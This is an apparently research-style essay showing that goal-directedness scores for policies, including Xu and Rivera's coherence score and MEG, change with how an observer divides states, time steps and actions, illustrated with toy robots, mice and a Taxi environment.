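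Imagine a robot in a hallway between two rooms. It picks one, goes in and stays there. The robot is patient, which here means that only its average reward in the long run matters, and the time it spends in the hallway counts for nothing. Only the states in which the robot can settle have rewards, and these are independent and uniform between 0 and 1. (Xu and Rivera use −1 to 1, which makes no difference, because stretching or shifting all the rewards together never changes which room is best.)

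Xu and Rivera put rewards on transitions in their experiments on small MDPs. This example rewards only final states, which keeps the sums short and is supported by an argument in the discussion under *Measuring Coherence of Policies in Toy Environments*. If a policy can collect a reward at every step, some reward function will always make it optimal. With rewards only at the end, a policy can contradict itself, for example by going from A to B when it could have stayed at A, and then from B back to A. The scores below are illustrations calculated from the published definition under these simplified assumptions.

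### Sub-states the robot can choose

If each room is one state, each has the higher reward half the time. A random policy also picks each room half the time, so going left and going right both score 1.

Now put a lamp with n settings in the right-hand room. The robot chooses a setting once it is inside, and the encoding records each setting as a separate final state. There are now n + 1 final states, and each is equally likely to have the highest reward, because the rewards are independent and come from the same distribution. Since n of these states are on the right, going right is optimal with probability n/(n + 1). A random policy still turns right half the time. So

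score of going right = (n/(n + 1)) / (1/2) = 2n/(n + 1)

score of going left = (1/(n + 1)) / (1/2) = 2/(n + 1)

With two settings, the scores are 4/3 and 2/3. As n grows, they approach 2 and 0.

Xu and Rivera score complete policies, which also include a choice of lamp setting, but the result is the same. With two settings, "go right and switch the lamp on" has probability 1/3 under reward sampling and 1/2 · 1/2 = 1/4 under random policy sampling, so the ratio is again 4/3. A complete policy for a robot that goes left also includes a lamp setting that the robot will never use. With n settings, this multiplies both probabilities by 1/n, so the ratio doesn't change.

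The score for going right depends on how finely the observer divides each room. If the encoding divides the left-hand room into m states and the right-hand room into n, going right scores 2n/(m + n). One could defend the higher score because the lamp is a real option that the two-state description left out, but the left-hand room also has options, since the robot could park in any corner of it. If the lamp has a dimmer and the left-hand room remains one state, an observer who distinguishes two levels gets 1.33 for going right, and one who distinguishes a hundred gets 1.98.

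The score also depends on whether switching the lamp on or off is treated as a separate decision. An observer could just as well treat "go right and switch the lamp on" as a single action, which gives three actions in the hallway: left, right with the lamp on, and right with the lamp off. Each then has probability 1/3 under both reward sampling and random policy sampling, so every score is 1. Reward sampling still favours the right-hand room because of its extra final state, but random policy sampling now favours it equally.

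Turner, Smith and colleagues prove a more general result about patient agents in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (2019). They consider every way of shuffling any given reward function's rewards among the states. If one set of places to settle contains a copy of another, at least as many of the shuffled versions favour the larger set as favour the smaller one. Turner and Tadepalli give a stronger bound in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022). In a toy environment with a dead end and three other states where the agent can stay put, at least three-quarters of the shuffled versions favour avoiding the dead end, which matches the formula n/(n + 1) when n = 3. They add that perhaps only one reward function in a million would make it optimal for Pac-Man to die immediately.

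A figure like that depends on how many ways of staying alive the model of the game distinguishes. Critics have objected that what looks like one state might be a million similar ones. *MDPs are not subjective* replies that the agent's implementation and the task's dynamics determine the model. Turner and colleagues' measure of power, the average reward an agent could attain from a state across random reward functions, also depends on how the states are divided. For the right-hand room, it is 1/2 if the room is a single state and 2/3 if the robot can choose between two lamp settings.

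### Sub-states the robot cannot choose

Suppose there are three rooms. Two have steady light, and the light in the third flickers at random among n equally common levels. The robot cannot control the flicker. If the encoding treats each level as a separate state, the third room is worth the average of n independent rewards, while each steady room is worth a single reward.

Averaging shrinks the spread because a high reward at one level is usually averaged with lower rewards at others. A single uniform reward exceeds 0.9 one time in ten. For the average of two to exceed 0.9, both must be near the top, which happens one time in fifty. The flickering room is therefore usually middling, and is less often either the best or the worst room, but only being the best counts towards the score.

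To calculate the effect, call the flickering room's average m. A steady room is worth less than m with probability m, so both steady rooms are worth less with probability m². The chance that the flickering room is best is the expected value of m², which equals the square of the mean of m plus its variance. The mean is 1/2. A single uniform reward has variance 1/12, and averaging n of them divides the variance by n. Hence

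P(flickering room is best) = 1/4 + 1/(12n) = (3 + 1/n)/12

A random policy picks the room one time in three, so choosing it scores (3 + 1/n)/4, where n is the number of levels. The score is 1 with one level and 0.875 with two, and it falls towards 0.75 as n grows.

| Sub-states n | Lamp: going right | Lamp: going left | Flicker: third room | Flicker: each steady room |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
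| 2 | 1.33 | 0.67 | 0.875 | 1.06 |
| 10 | 1.82 | 0.18 | 0.775 | 1.11 |
| 100 | 1.98 | 0.02 | 0.753 | 1.12 |

The effect is modest with three rooms, but it grows quickly with the number of steady rooms. If there are nine steady rooms, choosing the flickering one scores 0.36 with two levels, and the score tends to 10/512, or about 0.02, as the number of levels grows. If there is only one steady room, flickering has no effect, because the average is equally likely to be above or below the other room's reward.

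The flicker is physical, and a robot that chooses such a room gives up some control over what it gets. But the number of levels depends on the observer's light meter. Every room also changes in countless ways the robot cannot control, as dust settles and the temperature drifts. If the encoding divided all three rooms equally finely, each choice would score 1 again.

Gallow reaches similar results in the philosophy paper *Instrumental Divergence*, which considers what an imagined superintelligent agent would do if its desires were random. With two options, both are equally likely to be the rational choice. With three or more, an option is more likely to be best if it leaves less to chance. Gallow proves this for normally distributed desires, where the spread of an option's expected value is proportional to √Σp² and the p are the probabilities of its possible outcomes. For n equally likely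 outcomes, √Σp² is 1/√n. Gallow also proves that each of k options has at least a 1/2^(k−1) chance of being best. For three options the minimum is 1/4, the same as the limit for the flickering room.

That minimum holds only if no two options can lead to the same outcome, and the encoding partly determines what counts as the same outcome. Suppose the light is always on in the first room and always off in the second, while in the third a coin toss permanently sets it on or off when the robot enters. An encoding that records both the room and the light has four final states, and choosing the third room scores 0.875. If the encoding records only the light, there are two final states, and choosing the third room is a gamble between them. A gamble cannot be worth more than the better of its two outcomes, so choosing the third room scores 0, and choosing either of the others scores 1.5. Both encodings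 give the correct probability of every outcome they record.

### Rooms as continuous spaces

A real room has no fixed number of states. Suppose a robot wanders evenly over the floor of whichever room it picks, and an observer divides the floors into smaller and smaller tiles with independent rewards. A room's average reward over n tiles has variance 1/(12n), which tends to 0 as n grows. In the limit every room is worth exactly 1/2, so the hypothesis that the robot has a goal no longer makes any room a likelier choice than another.

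For any finite number of tiles, one room is still slightly better than the rest. But once the rooms differ by less than ε, the tolerance Xu and Rivera allow for imperfect agents, every choice is acceptable and the score no longer depends on which room the robot chooses.

Ollivier (2025), in *Tackling the Zero-Shot RL Loss Directly*, deals with this problem for another purpose. In zero-shot reinforcement learning, a system first learns about an environment without rewards, then must perform well on a new task as soon as it receives a description of the reward function. Training a system directly for this requires a prior over tasks, which is a probability distribution over the reward functions that might come up. Ollivier wants priors that still make sense in continuous spaces.

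The solution is to scale the rewards by a reference distribution ρ, which assigns a weight to each part of the space. Ollivier takes ρ from the states in the training data. In the "white noise" prior, each state s has an independent, normally distributed reward with mean 0 and variance 1/ρ(s), so rewards vary more in states with less weight.

This scaling exactly offsets the averaging. Let a room A have total weight ρ(A), and divide it into tiles with weights ρ_i. If the robot divides its time among the tiles in proportion to those weights, the variance of its average reward is

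Σ (ρ_i/ρ(A))² · (1/ρ_i) = 1/ρ(A)

The score no longer depends on the number of tiles. If the three rooms from the last example have equal weight, and the third divides its share equally among its light levels, choosing the flickering room scores 1 however many levels there are. This requires the rewards to be normally distributed, because an average of independent normal rewards is also normal, but an average of independent uniform rewards is not uniform, even after rescaling.

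The same scaling makes the lamp problem slightly worse. If the left-hand and right-hand rooms each have a weight of 1/2, and the right-hand room's weight is split equally between two lamp settings, the left-hand room's reward has variance 2 and each lamp setting's reward has variance 4. The better of the two settings then has a higher reward than the left-hand room with probability 0.70, compared with 0.67 when all the variances are equal, so going right scores 1.39 instead of 1.33.

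Assuming that the robot's rewards for the two lamp settings are independent inflates the lamp's score. A second prior in Ollivier's paper instead makes rewards similar in states that tend to follow one another in the data. To see how much similarity could help, suppose that the rewards for the two lamp settings have a correlation of 0.9 and that all three rewards are normal with equal variance. Going right then scores 1.10. But the observer now has to decide how similar the settings are, and a rule based on which states follow one another depends on the length of a time step.

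When training a system, it makes sense to take ρ from the training data. A researcher scoring a robot has several options, such as floor area, the time people spend in each room, or the time a robot acting at random would spend there. The last depends on the list of actions, as the mouse's base rate did. Still, I think choosing ρ explicitly is better than counting states, because anyone can then see how much weight the kitchen gets and dispute it.

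### Rewarding only a few states

Xu and Rivera treat sparse rewards as simple ones because a sparse reward function has fewer values to specify.

In the extreme case, exactly one of N states has a positive reward. If a house has ten rooms and each is one state, the kitchen is the goal with probability 0.10. If we divide the kitchen into 100 tiles and leave the other nine rooms whole, there are 109 states, and the goal is in the kitchen with probability 100/109, or 0.92. A random policy that first picks a room still goes to the kitchen one time in ten, so the score of a robot that heads for the kitchen rises from 1 to 9.2.

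Dividing the kitchen also changes which goals count as simple. In the ten-state encoding, "be in the kitchen" needs one non-zero reward, so it is as sparse as a goal can be. In the 109-state encoding, it needs 100, which makes it one of the densest goals available. The sparse goals now include "be on the third tile from the sink", which the first encoding could not express and which few people would call simpler than "be in the kitchen".

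Rewarding a fixed percentage of states does not help. Suppose that each of the ten rooms has 100 tiles and that 1 per cent of the 1,000 tiles have rewards. These ten tiles are spread over six or seven rooms on average, so a reward function that is very sparse when each tile is a state becomes fairly dense when each room is a state.

The distinction between controllable and uncontrollable sub-states also works differently here. Suppose that the robot cannot choose a tile and simply wanders over the whole kitchen. If the only reward is on one kitchen tile, the robot collects it one per cent of the time, which still beats collecting nothing in the other rooms. So going to the kitchen is optimal with probability 0.92, and the score again rises to 9.2. If every state has a uniform random reward, averaging over the 100 tiles makes the kitchen's score fall from 1 to about 0.02. The same division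 of the same floor thus makes the score about nine times as high under one reward distribution and about fifty times lower under the other. (A tolerance for imperfect policies could remove the increase, since the robot's advantage from being in the kitchen is only a hundredth of the reward.)

*Measuring Coherence of Policies in Toy Environments* acknowledges that the choice of sparsity is unsettled. Its main version draws the number of rewarded transitions uniformly, so on average half of all transitions have rewards, and the post mentions that one could favour much smaller numbers. But if only one transition has a reward, and the agent can get from any state to any other, most policies score 0, because an optimal policy would have to head for that transition from every state.

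Ollivier's reference distribution, ρ, solves the counting problem for a single goal. The goal state is drawn from ρ, so if the kitchen has a weight of 0.10, it contains the goal with probability 0.10, however many tiles it has. The lamp also stops mattering, because the goal is in the right-hand room half the time whether the lamp has two settings or a hundred. The goal state gets a reward of 1/ρ. Without this scaling, the values would vanish in a continuous space, because a policy with any randomness has no chance of hitting one exact point.

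The problem with the lamp returns when there are several goals of different value. Each lamp setting has little weight, so any goal that falls on one gets a large reward and tends to count for more than a goal in the undivided room. Ollivier notes that, with suitable scaling, this prior becomes white noise as the number of goals grows.

Xu and Rivera mention a different approach by the AI alignment researcher Vanessa Kosoy, who measures the simplicity of a utility function by the length of the shortest program that computes it. The program for "be in the kitchen" could stay short however many tiles there are, provided that the programming language has a short way to refer to the kitchen. However, nobody can compute this measure in practice.

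### Random environments

Dividing rooms changes the transition graph, the network of states and the moves between them. Xu and Rivera's classifier experiment on ten-state MDPs gives some idea of which features of that graph matter. They generated 10,000 MDPs in which every state had a self-loop (an action that leads back to the same state), and put random rewards on a random number of transitions. They computed optimal policies for half of the MDPs and picked policies at random for the other half, and the classifiers had to tell the two kinds of policy apart.

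The classifiers received different kinds of information about each policy. One set of features contained the policy itself and the full transition table. Another recorded the number of steps the policy takes before it enters a loop, and the length of the loop. A third recorded the self-loops that the policy takes and its "out-arrows", which count the states directly reachable from those it visits.

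Self-loops were the best predictor, followed by out-arrows and then the distance to a loop. Combining features improved accuracy by only about 0.01 to 0.04, and a small neural network did no better than logistic regression. Policies with more out-arrows were more likely to come from the optimal half. Xu and Rivera take this as evidence that their score is connected to power-seeking, since Turner and colleagues had predicted that optimal policies would tend to keep more options available.

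The two best predictors both depend on how an observer draws the boundaries between states. Suppose a robot patrols back and forth between two halves of a room. If each half is a state, the patrol is a two-step loop with no self-loop. If the observer merges the halves, the same patrol becomes a self-loop, which the classifiers associate with random policies. Dividing a room where the robot can move freely has the opposite effect and also adds out-arrows. An optimal agent may well avoid idling, but whether a robot counts as idling depends on how large the states are.

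Xu and Rivera found a roughly uniform spread of optimal policies in the MDPs without such structure, where each action could lead to any state with random probabilities. Across 10,000 reward functions, the most common policy occurred between one and three times, and sparser rewards did not make the spread less uniform. The result was similar but slightly weaker for deterministic MDPs in which each action led to a randomly chosen state.

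The room example suggests why this happens. When every action can lead to every state, no action gives access to more states than another, so nothing corresponds to the room with extra lamp settings. Each action also averages over all ten states, much as the flickering light averages over its levels. In the random deterministic MDPs, some states happen to have more ways out than others, which would explain the weaker result.

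If the optimal policies were uniform, every policy in such an environment would score about 1. A robot that pursued a goal perfectly would get the same score as one that picked its actions at random, because its policy would be no more common among optimal policies than among random ones. A high score would require both a suitable policy and an environment where some choices lead to more places than others. The encoding partly determines which choices those are.

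But the experiment cannot establish uniformity that precisely. If all of the million or so policies were equally likely to be optimal, 10,000 draws would contain about 48 matching pairs, and the most common policy would usually appear twice. If only a tenth of the policies could be optimal, those would score about 10 and the rest 0. There would then be nearly 500 matching pairs, but the most common policy would still usually appear only three times. Counting matching pairs would therefore distinguish these two possibilities much better than looking at the most common policy.

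## One walk recorded in long or short time steps

When a mouse's walk counts as a single choice between towards and away, a mouse that gets the cheese four times in five has a MEG of 0.19. An observer using shorter time steps could record the same walk as four decisions. If the cheese is four steps away and the mouse has time for only four steps, it must take every step in the right direction to get the cheese. A mouse that picks each step at random then succeeds one time in 16, instead of one time in two. The original mouse still succeeds four times in five, but its MEG rises to 1.73.

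### From one decision to n decisions

To see where 1.73 comes from, assume that every action has a certain result and that only the final outcome has any utility. Let V(s, t) be the softened maximum of the action values in state s at step t. The soft-optimal policy gives each action the probability exp(β · (Q(s, a, t) − V(s, t))). The mouse earns nothing on the way, so Q(s, a, t) is simply V(s′, t+1), the value of the state it enters. If we multiply the probabilities of all the steps in a walk, each intermediate V appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, and they cancel. This leaves

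P(walk) = exp(β · U(walk)) / Σ exp(β · U(walk′))

where the sum runs over every possible sequence of steps. The soft-optimal policy therefore treats n decisions as one choice among 2ⁿ walks, and the formula for a single decision applies with a base rate of 1/2ⁿ:

MEG = p · log(p · 2ⁿ) + (1 − p) · log((1 − p)/(1 − 1/2ⁿ))

With p = 0.8 and n = 4, the score is 2.04 − 0.31 = 1.73. For larger n, the score is very close to 0.55n − 0.50, so each added step raises it by about 0.55 nats (0.8 · log 2). MacDermott and colleagues describe a mouse that smells the cheese and chooses a direction twice. If both moves have to be right, the mouse's score under the formula is 0.67.

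The table shows illustrative scores for four mice, all calculated from this formula.

| Steps n | Cheese 4 times in 5 | The same, per step | Always gets it | Gets it half the time | Never gets it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.19 | 0.19 | 0.69 | 0 | 0.69 |
| 2 | 0.67 | 0.33 | 1.39 | 0.14 | 0.29 |
| 4 | 1.73 | 0.43 | 2.77 | 0.73 | 0.065 |
| 10 | 5.04 | 0.50 | 6.93 | 2.77 | 0.001 |
| 100 | 54.95 | 0.55 | 69.31 | 33.96 | 0 |

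Dividing by the number of steps works only for the mouse that never misses. For the 4-in-5 mouse, the 0.50 in the approximation is the entropy of its success or failure. It is subtracted once per walk, however many steps the walk has, so the deduction per step shrinks as the number of steps grows. Dividing by the highest possible score has the same flaw, since the mouse gets 28 per cent of the maximum with one step and 62 per cent with four. Dividing by the duration in seconds doesn't help either, because the walk takes equally long however many steps it is recorded in.

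The clock also affects which mouse scores higher. With one step, the mouse that never gets the cheese scores well above the 4-in-5 mouse, because MEG treats consistent avoidance as goal-directed. With four steps it scores almost nothing, because a random mouse nearly always misses the cheese too. (If the target variable also recorded whether the mouse reached the empty end, a mouse that always walked straight there would score 2.77.)

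The mouse that succeeds half the time might pick an end at random and then walk straight to it. If the walk is recorded as one step, the mouse scores 0, which is correct if the question is whether it wants cheese. With four steps it scores 0.73, slightly more than the faultless mouse scores with one. All of this score comes from walking straight, which a mouse moving at random rarely does.

The time limit also affects the score. If the mouse has six steps to cover the four-step distance, 8 of the 64 possible sequences reach the cheese, and the 4-in-5 mouse scores 1.19. Its score is lower than before, even though it makes more decisions, because a random mouse now has time to recover from a mistake.

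### Which turns the mouse could have made

Suppose the corridor is a tube too narrow for the mouse to turn round in, so it has to keep going once it sets off. An accurate four-step record then contains one real decision. If the record lists a single action at each later step, those steps each add log 1 = 0 to the score. If it lists two labels with the same effect, 8 of the 16 sequences lead to the cheese and the base rate is 1/2 again. The mouse scores 0.19 either way. It would score 1.73 only if the observer listed turns that it could not make.

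In a wide corridor the mouse can turn at every step, so recording the walk as one decision leaves out most of what it could have done. But an observer could keep the long time step and list all 16 walks as separate actions. One of them leads to the cheese, so the score is 1.73 again. If the observer merges the 15 unsuccessful walks into a single action called "away", the score returns to 0.19. When the result of each action is certain and only the final outcome matters, the length of the time step affects MEG only by changing which alternatives the observer lists.

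A physical standard for the time step could be the shortest interval in which the system can change course. Tallec, Blier and Ollivier (2019) point out in *Making Deep Q-learning Methods Robust to Time Discretization* that real sensors and motors have limited precision in time, which sets a lower bound on the step. An engineer could look up this limit for a robot, but in a simulation the programmer chooses it.

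Under this standard, however, a mouse with reflexes twice as fast as another's scores roughly twice as high for an identical walk. This is odd because a mouse that can turn round more often need not have any tendency to do so.

*Advantage Updating* (Baird, 1993) gives an example of such a re-encoding from control engineering. At each time step, a controller sets a number between 0 and 1, like the position of a dial. Baird makes the steps a hundred times shorter, adds the dial's position to the state and allows only two actions, turning the dial up or down by 0.01. He calls the two versions almost equivalent because an optimal policy for the second reaches a nearly optimal setting for the first in at most a hundred turns.

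The two versions have very different MEG scores. Suppose the dial starts at 0.5 and a controller always achieves its goal of a setting of at least 0.9. In the first version, a random choice among the 101 settings succeeds about one time in nine, and the controller's score is 2.2. In the second, a hundred random turns succeed about one time in 25,000, and its score is 10.1.

### When each action is too brief to matter

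Tallec and colleagues prove a result that explains what happens to the random mouse as the steps become shorter. If an agent picks a new random action at every step, the randomness averages out, and in the limit the agent follows a smooth, predictable path. For a mouse that moves left or right at the same speed, the average movement is zero, so the random mouse stands still. The base rate then falls to 0, and the score of any mouse that sometimes gets the cheese grows without limit. (This would not happen if the noise persisted from one step to the next.)

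The same averaging causes problems for the ε-greedy policy, a common model of imperfect agents that picks a random action on a fraction ε of steps and the best action on the rest. Suppose a mouse picks at random on one step in five. If each walk is a single step, the mouse misses the cheese one time in ten. If the steps are very short, it moves towards the cheese at four-fifths of its full speed and always arrives, given enough time. An error rate per step therefore can't be converted into an error rate per walk without specifying the length of a step.

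Shorter time steps also bring the values of different actions closer together. Suppose a mouse is five seconds from a piece of cheese worth 1, and the value is multiplied by 0.9 for each second of delay. If the mouse walks straight there, the cheese is worth 0.590. If it first goes the wrong way for a second, it arrives two seconds late and the cheese is worth 0.478. If it goes the wrong way for only a tenth of a second, the value is 0.578, and for a hundredth, 0.589. Each time the step becomes ten times shorter, one wrong action reduces the value by about a tenth as much.

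Tallec and colleagues prove this for systems that change smoothly:

Q(s, a) = V(s) + O(δt)

Here δt is the length of a step, V(s) is the value of following the policy from state s, and Q(s, a) is the value of taking action a for one step and then following the policy. O(δt) is a difference that shrinks at least in proportion to δt. The state can move only a short way in a short step, so if nearby states have similar values, every action leads to nearly the same value. In continuous time Q equals V for every action, so Q contains no information about which action is best.

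This is a serious problem for Q-learning, in which a system estimates the value of every action by trial and error and then picks the highest. When the true differences are tiny, small errors in the estimates decide the choice. Baird's solution is to store V separately from the advantage of each action, which is

A(s, a) = (Q(s, a) − max Q(s, a′)) / δt

Dividing by δt keeps the differences between actions from vanishing. Baird compared the two methods on a simple problem in which the controller steers a number x towards zero while keeping its movements small. He counted the steps each method took to learn the best policy to within 0.001.

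| Length of time step | Steps for Q-learning | Steps for advantage updating |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 382 | 196 |
| 0.1 | 239 | 214 |
| 0.01 | 1,003 | 216 |
| 0.0001 | 96,764 | 216 |
| 0.0000003 | 34,678,545 | 216 |

Baird gave Q-learning one advantage in the comparison by tuning its learning rate more carefully. But he drew a new random state at every step, so 216 very short steps still covered the whole range of x. A robot that has to move continuously from one state to the next would cover almost none of that range in the same number of steps.

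Tallec and colleagues extended the method to neural networks and tested it on simulated bodies, with five runs for each setting. For a four-legged robot called Ant, the step length ranged from 0.05 down to 0.002. Their method performed reasonably at every step length on a swinging pendulum, a two-legged walker and Ant. A standard Q-learning method got worse with shorter steps on Ant and on a running robot called Half-Cheetah, and became less stable on the pendulum. Results on a pole-balancing task were too noisy to interpret. On Half-Cheetah, their method was not clearly independent of the step length. They suggest that this robot can settle into different gaits, such as running on its head, so that nearby states may have very different values and the theorem's assumptions fail.

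These methods make learning depend less on the length of the time step, but they don't score behaviour. MEG refits β for each step length, as it does for each list of actions. In the example with p = 0.8, the best β rises from 0.69 when the walk is recorded as one step to 2.05 when it is recorded as four. If β stayed at 0.69 with four steps, the model mouse would get the cheese only 21 per cent of the time. A β estimated at one step length is therefore a poor measure of how rational the mouse is at another.

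The method researchers use to find the optimal policies can distort the reward-sampling score. An exact calculation can still rank actions whose values differ by a millionth, but Q-learning with very short steps may produce policies full of accidental choices, which would look more like random policies.

A wrong action does little harm only if it happens once. Xu and Rivera mostly consider policies with one fixed action per state, so a wrong action is repeated on every visit to that state. If one tile of the corridor has the wrong action, the mouse turns back there, returns on the next step and turns back again, so it never gets the cheese, however short the steps are.

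### Discounting by the second

Discounting affects Xu and Rivera's score but not MEG. A discount factor of 0.9 per step gives a planning horizon of roughly 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10 steps, beyond which rewards make little difference. The horizon is ten seconds if each step lasts a second, but only one second if we shorten the steps to a tenth of a second and keep the factor at 0.9.

Tallec and colleagues avoid this by raising the discount factor to the power δt. At ten steps per second, 0.9 becomes 0.9^0.1, or about 0.99, and the horizon is again about ten seconds. They also multiply a reward that accrues continuously by δt, so the mouse does not get ten times the reward for eating at the same rate. They rescaled the discount factor for the standard methods in their experiments too, so a shorter horizon does not explain why those methods failed.

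If the discount factor is not rescaled when the time step changes, an observer could mistake a patient mouse for one with little interest in food. Suppose a crumb worth 1 is one second to the left, a piece of cheese worth 3 is five seconds to the right, and the mouse has time for only one of them. With a discount factor of 0.9 per second, the crumb is worth 0.90 and the cheese 1.77, so the best policy is to go right. With a discount factor of 0.9 per tenth of a second, the crumb is worth 0.35 and the cheese 0.015, so going right no longer counts as optimal for these rewards, even though neither the mouse nor the food has changed.

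Rescaling solves this problem completely if the discount factor is stated per second. The observer still has to guess how patient the mouse is, but that guess doesn't depend on the length of the time step.

### A taxi that stays where it is

Xu and Rivera tested their score on Taxi, a larger, standard environment from OpenAI's Gym in which a taxi has to collect a passenger and deliver them to the right place. Taxi has 500 states and six actions: moving in four directions, picking up and dropping off. Trying to pick up or drop off a passenger in the wrong place leaves the state unchanged.

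Xu and Rivera trained 50 policies on sparse rewards, where only 1 per cent of the states had a substantial reward, and 50 on rewards drawn uniformly for every state. They used Q-learning for 10,000 episodes per policy, with a discount factor of 0.99. They then trained 40 classifiers, neural networks that take the graph of states and actions into account, to tell which kind of reward had produced each policy. With enough training the classifiers could do this well, but it was harder to determine whether they had learned to recognise goal-directedness.

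Xu and Rivera took policies trained on Taxi's normal rewards and randomly changed 70 to 80 of the actions, so that the taxi got stuck in loops. The AI alignment researcher John Wentworth calls a policy coherent in the long term if some assignment of values to states can explain all its choices without any immediate rewards. The damaged policies were incoherent by this definition, so they should have received lower ratings than the originals, but their ratings were about the same.

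In a second, more drastic change, Xu and Rivera swapped actions 0 and 1, 2 and 3, and 4 and 5 throughout each policy. In Taxi's numbering, this reverses every direction of travel and swaps picking up with dropping off. The ratings still did not change. Picking up and dropping off both usually leave the taxi in the same state, so a policy that stayed in a state before the swap generally still did afterward. Xu and Rivera see this as strong evidence that the classifiers were not measuring Wentworth's kind of coherence. They suggest that the classifiers may instead have tracked how often a policy stays in the same state.

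In another test that fits this explanation, they altered the normal Taxi policies so that the taxi moved in half of the states where it had stayed put. The classifiers scored these policies as even more typical of uniform rewards than the originals. Self-loops had also been the best predictor in the ten-state MDPs. But the exchange of actions also preserved other features of the policies, such as how often each pair of actions occurred, so it does not isolate the effect of staying put.

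The failed test may also be evidence about Wentworth's definition. Xu and Rivera trained a taxi on the normal rewards and checked how closely its action values matched what the definition requires. The mismatch grew with training, even as the taxi got better at its job. They describe the whole set of generalisation tests as inconclusive.

If the classifiers do track staying put, the score would depend on the length of the time step. Suppose a taxi takes one second to cross a square, and an observer records only which square it is in. With one record per second, a moving taxi is in a new square every time. With ten records per second, nine out of ten steps show no change, so a taxi on its way to a passenger looks mostly idle. This is an inference, since Xu and Rivera did not vary the length of a step.

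The direction of the change is harder to predict. When policies are compared with random ones, as in the ten-state experiments, a policy that stays put more often looks less goal-directed. When the comparison is between sparse and uniform rewards, the altered Taxi policies suggest the opposite, because those that stayed put less looked more typical of uniform rewards, the less goal-directed rating. The observer could also avoid the idle steps by recording how far the taxi has crossed each square, but that would add states and so increase the number of possible policies.

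## A pacing robot, with actions, clock or memory counted as part of the state

Xu and Rivera's classifiers seem to have responded to how often a taxi stayed where it was. A robot that paces between rooms A and B never stays where it is, although it could stop in either room. One observer might conclude that it has no goal, and another that it is on patrol. Both scores can support either conclusion, depending on what the state includes. The scores below are again illustrations calculated from the published definitions.

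### Rewards on rooms and rewards on moves

In each room the robot can stay or leave, so it has four deterministic policies: settle in A, settle in B, always stay, and always leave, which is pacing. A random policy is equally likely to be any of the four. As in the lamp example, we assume that the robot is patient and only its long-run average reward matters.

Suppose first that each room has its own reward, drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. Settling in the better room earns the higher reward, while pacing earns the average of the two. That average is below the higher reward unless the two rewards are equal, which has probability 0, so pacing scores 0. Settling in A and settling in B are each optimal half the time, and each scores 2.

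An impatient robot would get the same result for pacing. Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, characterise all the reward functions for which a given policy is optimal. Oh, in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, derives their condition for rewards that depend only on the state. The reward for being in a state is the same whatever the robot does next, so it drops out of the comparison between actions. A policy is then optimal exactly when, in every state, its action leads to at least as much future value as any other action would. For pacing, leaving A requires V(B) ≥ V(A), and leaving B requires V(A) ≥ V(B), so the two values must be equal. Under pacing,

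V(A) − V(B) = (R(A) − R(B)) / (1 + γ)

so the rewards must be equal too, whatever the discount factor.

Now put the rewards on moves instead, with one for staying in A, one for staying in B, and one for each crossing. Pacing is optimal for a patient robot if the average of the two crossing rewards, m, exceeds both staying rewards. The chance of this is the same as the chance that the flickering room with two light levels was better than both steady rooms:

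P(pacing is optimal) = 1/4 + 1/24 = 7/24

A random policy has a one in four chance of pacing, so pacing scores 7/6, or 1.17. For an impatient robot with discount factor γ, leaving A is optimal if (x + γy)/(1 + γ) exceeds the reward for staying in A, where x is the reward for crossing from A and y is the reward for crossing back. Swapping x and y gives the condition for B. The score becomes 1 + 2γ/(3(1 + γ)²). This is also 1.17 at Xu and Rivera's discount factor of 0.9, and it falls to 1 when γ is 0 and only the next reward counts.

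An observer who dislikes rewards on moves could get the same effect by giving the robot a memory, so that the state records whether it has just arrived in the room or just stayed there. Each of the four resulting states corresponds to one of the four moves, so rewarding states is now equivalent to rewarding moves. Pacing is again optimal with probability 7/24. But a policy now specifies an action for four states instead of two, so a random policy has only a 1 in 16 chance of always leaving, and pacing scores 14/3, or about 4.67. The extra factor of four comes from the two "just stayed" states, which a pacing robot never enters.

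Recording whether the time step is odd or even still leaves this score at 0, because the score covers what the robot would do in every state. At an even step, a pacing robot would move from A to B if it were in A, and from B to A if it were in B. Both moves can be optimal only if the two rooms are equally good at the next step.

### Four decisions under MEG

For MEG, let the robot start in room A and make four decisions, so that it reaches B, A, B and A. Suppose each room has a fixed utility and the robot adds up the utilities of the rooms it reaches. Pacing earns 2u(A) + 2u(B). A robot that decides at random is equally likely to be in either room after each decision, so its expected utility is the same. The best β is therefore 0, and so is MEG, whatever the two utilities are. (With three decisions the robot would reach B twice and A once, and a preference for B would score 0.17.)

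If the state also includes a clock, the utility can reward being at B after the first and third decisions and at A after the second and fourth. Only pacing collects all four rewards, so it is the only optimal behaviour and scores 4 log 2, or 2.77 nats, the maximum for four decisions.

This depends on the robot always starting in A. If it is equally likely to start in either room, it has a 50% chance of being in A at every step, whether it paces or moves randomly, and MEG returns to 0. Including memory in the state avoids this problem, because a utility for being in a different room from last time favours pacing from either starting point.

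| What the utility can depend on at each step | Robot starts in A | Robot starts in either room |
|---|---|---|
| The room | 0 | 0 |
| The room and the clock | 2.77 | 0 |
| The room and the previous room | 2.77 | 2.77 |
| Whether the robot stayed or left | 2.77 | 2.77 |

If the utility can depend on the clock, any other fixed route scores as high as the patrol. Suppose someone tosses four coins and programs the robot, which starts in A, to follow the results. There are 16 possible routes. If the utility depends only on the room, the two routes that keep the robot in one room score 2.77, the eight that split its time three to one score 0.52, and the six that split it equally score 0. The average is 0.61. If the utility can also depend on the clock, all 16 score 2.77, so MEG no longer distinguishes a patrol from a route chosen by coin tosses.

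### When every policy is optimal

The clock example is a special case of a general result that every deterministic policy is optimal for some utility function over histories and actions. One such function assigns 1 to an action if the policy would take it given everything that has happened so far, and 0 otherwise. The policy then earns 1 at every step, and anything that behaves differently earns less. If a wrong action could prolong the task, the utility must also stay at 0 after the first wrong action. When the sequence of states reveals the actions, as it does with the two rooms, a utility function over histories of states is enough.

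Policies that involve chance can also fit perfectly under MEG. Set the utility of action a after history h to log π(a | h), and set β to 1. The probabilities of the next actions add up to 1, so the softened maximum over them is log 1 = 0, and no value carries back from later steps. The soft-optimal policy is then π itself, and for n decisions

MEG = n · log |A| − (entropy of π)

When the target includes every history and action, MEG measures only how predictable the behaviour is. A robot that paces but stays put by mistake one time in five scores 0.77, and it would get the same score if it usually stayed put and moved by mistake one time in five.

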